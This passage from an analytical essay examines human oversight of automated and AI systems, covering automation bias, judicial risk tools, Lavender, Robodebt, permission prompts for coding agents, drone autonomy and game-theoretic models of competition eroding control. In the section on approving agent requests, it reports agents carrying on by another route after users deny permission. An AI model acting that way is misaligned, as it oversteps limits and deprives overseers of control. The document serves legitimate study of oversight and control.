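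Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for an important decision, the agency would have to publish a report showing that the decision is suited to an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that the proposed overseers can oversee it. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. If people and software are to work together, the agency would test the combination first on laypeople and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

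Green's proposal would have shown that much of the human control in his examples was nominal, but it needs someone above the agency with the power to refuse it permission. A city council can do this for its police department, but nobody can do it for two armies at war with each other. Green also acknowledges that even perfect overseers would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and could make it harder to oppose.

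### What the experiments show

Most of the experimental evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of conceptual arguments and of controlled studies in which people verify outputs in artificial tasks. Participants usually have less expertise than real overseers, but they have fewer distractions and no manager pressing them to hurry, so the results could overstate or understate how well real overseers do.

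*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the general public responded to AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of cases (143 times) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 times). The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. Their lower rate of following incorrect advice is encouraging for military oversight, but they differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The study also did not examine the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act when the machine does not alert them.

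Overseers can also fail while paying full attention. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce discrimination, some from a system without this feature, and some received none. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better displays or longer breaks would not change these priorities. If a company is losing customers to a less careful competitor, its interests may well conflict even more with those of the people its reviewers are supposed to protect.

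Studies of judges show why the choice of comparison matters. Comparing judges who have a tool with judges who do not shows whether the tool helps them. Testing whether judges improve on the tool's own results requires comparing judges who use the tool with the tool alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, covers both comparisons.

Risk assessment tools sometimes help judges. In pooled results from 2019, risk assessment was associated with lower odds of imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63, or 37 per cent lower) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85, or 15 per cent lower). But judges can often agree with a tool without any change in the quality of their decisions. In a study of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but they wrongly predicted reoffending, or failed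 to predict it, at rates not significantly different from those of judges who did not have the tool.

There is less evidence that people improve on the tool. *Man and machine* reports that in a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, however, describes the same experiment as showing no gain in accuracy.

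However, averages can hide good overseers. *Man and machine* also cites work from 2025 in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Adding more information to a statistical model improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the underperforming judges' decisions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the good judges were using relevant facts that the others ignored. Green, who is sceptical of oversight in general, likewise reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

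### Approving what agents ask to do

The makers of AI agents have data on many more approvals than any laboratory could collect. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one request in a hundred were dangerous.

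A better test is to give reviewers requests that are known to be dangerous. According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent). Their block rate fell from roughly 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue. An automatic classifier, which screens commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent) and did not get worse over time.

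Anthropic concludes that automatic screening matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its agents can work for longer when they do not wait for human approval. It says that business users who adopted the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though those users may already have been more productive. A classifier's catch rate should also be judged alongside its false alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap between catch rates of 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that it would be hard to call a company more careful than its rival if it relied on manual approval without the classifier.

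Some users bypass permission prompts that the developer has left in place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an older option that switched off every permission request, which the company considered unsafe in most situations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Because the study covered only reports of problems, it does not show how often automatic approval works without one.

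More automatic approval can also mean that users have moved to another form of control. jc-aiwiki, a set of personal notes on a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026, records that fully automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Users seem to be moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong ("on the loop"). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, offers a more pessimistic reading, that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

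Refusing a request does not always stop an agent either, because agents are designed to look for another route when the user denies permission. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, watched the agent carry on by a different approach, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. Users also cannot count on finding the problem later by reading the finished code. The effects of an agent's actions, such as opening a file or installing a package, may never appear in the code it delivers (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

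### Lavender and Robodebt

Israeli officers reportedly spent little time checking targets marked by the army's Lavender system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said that early in the war an officer would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

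At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the reported error rate held across the list, about 3,700 names would be mistakes, and the check could catch only those where the target was a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had once owned the militant's phone. The officers had little time, but the larger problem was that they were not checking for the errors the system was known to make.

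The army rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant legal definitions. Both sides could be partly right, because an army can have such a rule and officers can ignore it under pressure. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would do much to settle the question. Without them, outsiders have to weigh the claims of anonymous officers against those of an army defending its own conduct.

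In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the staff had more time in principle, but their managers wanted them to process many cases. Between 2016 and 2019 the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. The tax records covered whole years, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would assign her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe back benefits she was entitled to.

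Payslips would have exposed the mistake in her case. The EDPS reports that employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy. It adds that employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory. But a reviewer who checked only the program's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the formula. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme, which no competitor had forced the welfare agency to rush, was neither fair nor legal.

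### When oversight has worked

The successful overseers in these studies probably had information that the machine lacked. The better judges seem to have used additional information about the defendant. A caseworker who can phone a claimant has a similar advantage, but only if her workload leaves time for the call. If she sees only the data the program has already processed, she can do little more than repeat its calculation.

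People also do better when they form their own view before seeing the machine's. Green counts this among the few design changes with experimental support, and the EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage it. But it takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save, and it would make little sense for a program that screens thousands of payments an hour.

Exposing people to a system's mistakes during training can also reduce automation bias, though it does not remove it. Airport security goes further, using software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The screener can never assume that the next bag is harmless, and her employer learns how many threats she misses.

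A second reviewer is a less certain remedy. The EDPS recommends one for critical decisions, but people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort, each relying on the other. Having each reviewer judge the case without seeing the other's answer should reduce this problem, but it requires twice the staff of a single review.

With AI agents, asking users for approval less often may work better than asking more insistently. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably safe but not what the user wanted. Still, a user who reads a plan can at least judge the purpose of the work, which a single command rarely reveals. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

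An organisation can also arrange the work so that an inattentive overseer does less damage. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, designed software that could accept a claim but never decline one. It would approve simple cases, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass anything doubtful to staff. About 96 per cent of claims were already accepted, so most people would get a faster answer, and nobody would lose compensation because an inattentive official had approved an automated refusal. The software might still accept some claims that a careful official would have refused, but the fund would bear that loss instead of an injured person.

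## What human control costs, and which forms cost less

New Zealand's injury fund planned to pass only doubtful claims to its staff, so that it would not have to pay people to read all of its two million claims a year. The first premise of the argument about competition is that rivals who drop human control make savings of this kind. Keeping that control can delay each decision, and it can require paid reviewers or a communications link for a remote operator.

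Human control does not always take both time and money. When a ship's crew approves each shot of its missile defence, the approval takes time but adds nothing to the wage bill. A benefits office can spare the time for human review but has to pay the caseworkers who do it.

### Time and staff

Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 500 hours, or a full day's work for about 63 reviewers. If the software gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong and reviewers notice 60 per cent of the errors, they catch 60 of the day's 100 errors. That is a little over eight hours of work for each error caught. Full review pays for itself if the average error costs the company more than a reviewer's pay for that time.

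The losses from an organisation's wrong decisions often fall on someone else. A lender that wrongly turns down a good borrower at least loses the interest, but an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit saves money. Human review can therefore be worth far more to the public than it costs, yet leave the organisation that pays for it worse off.

The company could instead check a random 1 per cent of decisions, which takes five hours. On an average day the sample contains one error, which the reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of noticing, so they find about twelve errors over twenty working days. If the software's error rate doubled, they would find about 24. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, so the company would learn within a month or so that something had gone wrong. But more than 99 of each day's 100 errors would stand, so sampling cannot protect individuals. Each error found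 would also take just over eight hours of review on average, the same as under full review.

Review takes less time per error if the company can predict where the errors are. If half of them fell in 5 per cent of the decisions, checking only those decisions would take 25 hours and catch 30 errors, or one every 50 minutes. Sending doubtful claims to staff relies on this kind of prediction. It fails if the software does not flag the decisions likely to be wrong. A program that applies a wrong formula, as Robodebt's did, would not mark the affected cases as doubtful.

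The arithmetic also depends on the company hiring reviewers as its output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose output grew much faster than its supply of reviewers. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they did so in about ten months. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

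The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

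He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. Much of the human review may therefore have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects, and they treat its productivity gains as an upper bound.

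It is unclear how much longer AI-written code takes to review. At the same company, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging, but did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

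Review can also be light where there is no sales target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Whether the person improves the decision

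A human reviewer must be paid and may also make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

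The average combines two opposite results. People and the AI system together outperformed either alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the system, but they did worse than the system alone, by 0.54, when the system was better.

One set of experiments in the review shows both outcomes with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. A company that removed the person from the hotel task would save a wage and gain four percentage points of accuracy, but it would lose seventeen points by doing the same in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the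 AI system.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, which is the usual way of keeping a human in the loop. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, which is too few to say whether this works better.

The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were much the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI system alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may also have differed in other ways. AI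 agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

These experiments strengthen the first premise for the form of control in which a person approves or changes each answer. If AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a rival that drops the person will gain accuracy and save wages. But the experiments measure average performance, usually on tasks with a known answer. They show little about how much a reviewer helps in a rare disaster, or in the choices Kozlovski describes, which have no single right answer.

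### The communications link

A drone pilot in Ukraine may have time to choose a target but still lose control of the drone because Russian jamming cuts the radio link. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock" function. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. Some drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored maps.

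With target lock, a person still chooses what to attack, but once the link is lost, the pilot cannot steer away if a civilian walks into view. Jamming would also stop the pilot from steering away a drone without target lock, but that drone would be more likely to miss, which is why target lock makes the weapon more reliable.

A benefits office can choose how much to spend on review, but a pilot's enemy largely determines how hard the link is to maintain. More jamming makes human control in flight harder, however much the pilot's side values it. The first premise is therefore strongest here.

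Russia may have gone further than target lock. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reported in July that a Russian drone which hit a Ukrainian facility had a camera and a computer but lacked the usual antenna for operator control. The report relies on Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, and concerns a single drone. If he is right, nobody could have called that drone back. But a facility does not move, so a person may have chosen it before launch, as with a long-range missile. The missing antenna is therefore much stronger evidence that Russia gave up control during the flight than that software selected the target.

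Autonomous functions also save staff, so a better radio would not remove every reason for autonomy. A representative of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics, quoted in 24tv.ua's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь*, said that these functions let one operator control more drones at once, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, cited in the same article, existing technology can automate up to 95 per cent of intercepting an enemy drone, leaving the operator to designate the target.

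Even so, armed forces have their own reasons to keep some control. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself might develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable from a military standpoint. An army that has people choose targets because its software is unreliable could stop doing so once the software improves.

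### What it costs to have no control

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm sold 75,000 futures contracts tied to American share prices, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The trader could have managed the sale personally or passed it to a broker, but instead used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The program finished in 20 minutes, while a sale of that size would normally take about five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The Dow Jones share index fell to nearly 990 points, or 9.1 per cent, below its opening level that day, then recovered much of the loss before the market closed.

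Trading volume also rises when people panic, and if it doubled, the program would sell twice as fast, even if buyers were disappearing and the price was collapsing. An attentive trader would probably have noticed this weakness. American regulators concluded that the sale had triggered the crash, but markets were already under stress that afternoon, so the program was unlikely to be the only cause.

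Dropping human control saved the firm several hours of a trader's attention. It presumably got worse prices for its own contracts, but many of the losses fell on strangers who happened to sell at the wrong moment. A firm comparing the cost of a trader with the cost of a program would have no reason to count those losses. As with the wrongly refused benefit, a rival can therefore gain from dropping control even when the total damage is far greater than the saving.

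The trader could have set the program to stop selling below a certain price, which would have taken a minute or two and slowed nothing while the market was calm. The crash therefore does not show that a person should have approved every order.

### Limits, halts and second chances

A price floor is a form of control that people exercise before the system starts. Safety engineers often think of control this way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a controller keeps a system within set safety constraints, and has lost control when the system operates outside them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point in reply to the claim that humans will remain in control. It argues that bounded permissions and automatic monitoring can relieve human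 supervisors, provided these measures still constrain the system when conditions change.

Setting a limit takes hardly any more work when it covers more decisions. A company might let a payment agent spend up to 500 euros at a time with known suppliers. Someone needs an hour to work out that rule, whether the agent makes ten payments or ten thousand. The hard part is foreseeing what could go wrong. An agent that made a thousand mistaken payments of 499 euros would lose the company almost half a million euros without breaking the rule, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

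A trading halt is a limit that also gives people time to think. The New York Stock Exchange introduced its rule in 1988. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people set the level while they are calm, so nobody has to choose it during a panic. The level still has to be right, because a halt set at 10 per cent would not be triggered by a fall of 9.1 per cent, and one set at 2 per cent could interrupt trading on an ordinary bad day. A benefits office could use the same device and suspend its software whenever the share of refusals rose well above normal. On most days this would not delay any decisions.

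An organisation can also make its decisions easier to undo. It can hold a large payment for a day, or suspend an account before deleting it. The software company that He and colleagues studied could reverse a bad change after merging it, which probably made light review less dangerous, but it could not have taken back customer data that leaked in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that where a decision is irreversible, control exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. This applies to drone strikes, which no later appeal can undo.

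Appeals use information that the organisation lacks, because people usually know their own circumstances better than a reviewer does. In the earlier example of 10,000 daily decisions, if half of the 100 people who suffer an error appeal, along with 150 people whose decisions were correct, the office receives 200 appeals. At half an hour each, these take 100 hours and can correct up to 50 errors, compared with 500 hours and 60 errors caught under full review.

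Part of this saving comes from moving work onto the people affected, who must notice the mistake, find their documents and wait. Those who are ill, or do not understand the letter, may never appeal. Nobody appeals against errors in their favour, so the office would still need to check a sample of decisions to find them.

### The power to stop, and a test for it

Giving someone the authority to stop a process has almost no downside until they use it. Using it can cause large losses, and the person who does so may expect blame. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish the worker for doing so. Without this protection, a junior employee would have to be very sure of a fault before pulling the cord.

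Regulators can also leave powers unused. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so its reluctance may only partly explain the collapse.

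Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for whether an organisation's control is real. The organisation should name the person who owns each important decision and give the date from which the arrangement applies. It should publish a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Finally, it should have used its power to stop the system or tested that power under independent observation, or else admit that it has done neither. The supervisor of a hundred agents has a stop button that nobody has tried, so her company would fail this last requirement unless it said so openly. A high count of stops could reflect either alert supervisors or careless work earlier on.

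Developers of the most advanced AI systems would also publish a build time and a review time for each new generation. The build time runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The review time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. Neither shows that a system is safe, because a long review can be a bad one. Comparing them can reveal whether a developer has started on the next system before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". They measured something similar when they compared the growth in pull requests with the growth in reviewers.

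A developer can publish its two times without slowing down or revealing what its systems can do, so its rivals gain little by refusing to publish theirs, and the first premise hardly applies. A developer that promised to wait until the checks were finished would lose time, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would make that promise binding only once enough competitors had signed up.

Until an independent supervisor exists, though, each developer would keep its own clocks and could start the building clock late. Three of the four people who propose this test disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The four illustrate the test with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but don't offer these as evidence that it would work for AI.

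AI agents can keep running long after the person who started them has changed jobs. One less burdensome proposal is to give each agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it, even if nobody had noticed a problem and pressed a stop button.

### Organisations that cannot afford to stop

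An organisation may be able to turn a system off and still not do it because it has come to depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen in finance, medicine or logistics. Managers keep the legal authority and physical access to turn the system off, but they no longer have another way to do the work. A hospital that stopped its scheduling software in the morning might have to cancel the afternoon's operations. Its managers would have good reason to tolerate a suspected fault, and that reason would become stronger the longer they relied on the software.

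Sienicki and Sienicki reply that an organisation can avoid dependence if it keeps an independent fallback, retains people with the necessary expertise and tests the transition. Each of these brings back some of the cost that automation removed. To make every decision by hand during a stoppage, the company with 10,000 daily decisions would need at least the 63 people it had hoped to do without. If it handled only the most urgent tenth and let the others wait, six or seven might be enough, assuming that making a decision takes no longer than checking one.

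Those six or seven people would lose their skill if they only waited for an emergency. The company could have them decide a random sample of cases each day before they see the software's answers. This would keep them in practice, and the company could compare their answers with the software's to see whether its error rate was changing. It could then switch the software off for an hour on a quiet day to find out whether they can manage without it.

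Partial and automatic stops also make it easier to stop a system that people depend on. A hospital that would never stop its software for the whole building may be willing to stop it for one ward. An automatic stop does not require a manager to decide to act, although a manager who fears the disruption can raise the level at which it triggers, or disable it. Giving an outsider control of the stop would make this harder. But the outsider may hesitate for the same reason as the manager, because stopping the system would harm the people who depend on it.

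A rival that keeps no fallback saves the wages of six or seven people. That is about a tenth of what it would save by dropping full review, and in many businesses it may be too little to decide who wins. The rival also risks having to choose between running a faulty system and closing until someone repairs it. Fallback staff are less useful to an army when jamming cuts the link to a weapon in flight, because no number of trained people at the other end can stop the weapon.

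## When competition wears control away: the models

The second premise of the argument about competition is that a company that saves money by doing without reviewers and fallback staff can use the saving to win customers or contracts. If it can't, it doesn't threaten its rivals. Economists test such claims with games, simplified contests in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A small game with invented numbers can show when two rivals will give up control that both would rather keep.

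### Two companies and one contract

Two companies compete for a contract worth 100. Keeping human control over their software costs each of them 10. If both keep it, or both drop it, each wins half the time. If only one drops it, that company works faster and wins 80 per cent of the time. A company that drops control also bears an expected loss, F, from errors that a person would have stopped.

When both keep control, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. A lone keeper can expect only 20 − 10 = 10, while the lone dropper expects 80 − F. When both drop control, each expects 50 − F. If F is 15, a company's results are:

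| | Rival keeps control | Rival drops control |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps control** | 40 | 10 |
| **Company drops control** | 65 | 35 |

Each company does better by dropping control, whatever its rival does. It gets 65 instead of 40 if the rival keeps control, and 35 instead of 10 if the rival drops it. This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, so both companies drop control and get 35 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had kept it.

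The same thing happens for any F between 10 and 40. Each company gains by dropping control whenever F is below 40, but if both drop it, both end up worse off whenever F is above 10. If F is under 10, both gain by dropping control, because control was never worth its cost to them. If F is over 40, neither drops it.

The upper limit of 40 is the 10 that a company saves by dropping control plus the 30 it gains from a better chance of winning. If dropping control saved money but did not improve the company's chances, it would be profitable only if F were below 10, and both companies would then be better off without control anyway. So the cost of control, the argument's first premise, does not create a trap by itself. The trap also requires the second premise, and the range of F that produces it narrows as the advantage shrinks. If a company that dropped control alone won 55 per cent of the time,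 the trap would exist only for F between 10 and 15.

The conclusion that control disappears also depends on F staying small enough, which none of the four premises includes. A company that expects large losses from its errors will keep control even if its rival does not.

### Penalties and trust

Suppose that F is still 15, but a company that drops control while its rival keeps it pays a penalty of 30. The lone dropper then gets 35 instead of 65, less than the 40 it would get by keeping control, so mutual control is stable. Mutual dropping is also stable, because each company still gets 35 that way and would get only 10 if it alone went back to human control.

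Each company's choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. If a company thinks its rival will keep control with probability q, keeping control is worth 10 + 30q, while dropping it is worth 35 whatever the rival does. Keeping control is therefore better only if q is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. A penalty of 50 would lower that threshold to 50 per cent. A penalty of 30 on every company that drops control, whatever its rival does, would remove the need for trust, because dropping control would then be worth 5, while keeping it would be worth at least 10.

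Trust is harder to sustain among many rivals. Suppose that if any company gives up control, each of the others is as badly off as if it alone had kept control. A company with one rival can safely keep control if it is 95 per cent sure that the rival will too. If it has four rivals and is 95 per cent sure of each, and they decide independently, the chance that all four keep control is only 81 per cent, which is slightly too low for the company to keep control safely.

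### When outsiders bear the harm

F counts only what the company itself loses. Suppose a company that drops control causes 60 of expected harm, 15 to itself and 45 to others. Without a penalty, both companies still drop control. They get 70 between them and cause 90 of harm to others, for a combined result of −20, compared with 80 if both had kept control. If each company had to pay for all 60, neither would drop control.

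If the company bore only 5 of the 60, the two rivals would no longer face a dilemma, because each would get 45 if both dropped control and only 40 if both kept it. Neither would want to promise mutual restraint. Only the people harmed, or somebody acting for them, would have a reason to object. The firm whose selling program triggered the 2010 crash was in much the same position, because strangers bore many of the losses.

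Experts see a similar mismatch in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, but held developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. They ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, and estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that these dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. These figures are averages of opinions, and the panel had no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

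### Races for a dangerous technology

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, every team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

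The scoring rule makes close races the most dangerous. A leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.5 can choose a safety level of almost 0.3 and still finish first, even if the rival takes no precautions. If the rival is at 0.75, the leader must keep its safety level below 0.05 to be sure of finishing first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information about where teams stand in the race also raises the danger. A team that knows its rivals are close behind also knows that taking precautions could let them overtake it. But such information could also make a race safer by showing a leader that no rival is near.

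The second premise is an assumption of the model, so the results cannot confirm it and show only what would follow if it were true. Safety lowers a team's score by definition, so a careful team can never gain speed by avoiding a serious mistake.

States may also be able to wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce the risks they share, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A state far behind would be risking disaster for a small chance of winning. This contradicts the third premise, that an actor left behind must copy its rivals. Waiting is less attractive in races between highly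 hostile states, where losing is worse.

These models assume that players think ahead. In evolutionary models, players only have to imitate whoever is doing well, which fits the case where control becomes rarer although nobody has changed their mind about its value. In an evolutionary version of the worked game, with F at 15 and no penalty, if 99 per cent of companies keep control, they average 39.7 and the few that have dropped it average 64.7. Companies that drop control stay 25 ahead however common they become, so the practice spreads until every company has dropped control and gets 35. With a penalty of 30 for dropping control alone, a market drifts back to full control if more than 83 per cent of companies start with it, and loses control if fewer do.

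*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) presents an evolutionary model of AI development in which developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move faster, so one moving 1.5 times as fast would finish a 30-round race in 20 rounds. The model treats short and long races separately, which makes sense because a distant prize should matter less than the costs and earnings of each round. An accident hurts only the unsafe developer, so the model leaves out the shared disasters of Armstrong's race and the harm to outsiders.

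### The security dilemma

Fear alone can start an arms race between states that want only to defend themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this "security dilemma" in 1978. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, Jervis showed how a state that arms for its own safety threatens others, which respond and leave everyone less secure.

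The same could happen with human control. An army might let its missile defence fire without human approval because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the faster system is only for defence, so it stops requiring approval for its own weapons. A false alarm on either side could then start a war before anyone checks it.

Dasdan reads the security dilemma as a case where arming is each state's best choice whatever the others do, which would make it a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that arms purely out of fear would stop if it could be sure of its neighbour, so it faces a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

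Dasdan argues that AI development meets all the conditions for a failure of this kind, and cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is good evidence that they felt forced to match each other's numbers, but weaker evidence about human control, since most military drones still needed a human operator in 2025.

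### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

In the worked game, a large enough F stops both companies from dropping control. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players will race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) if the winner gains a large enough advantage, however terrible the shared catastrophe would be.

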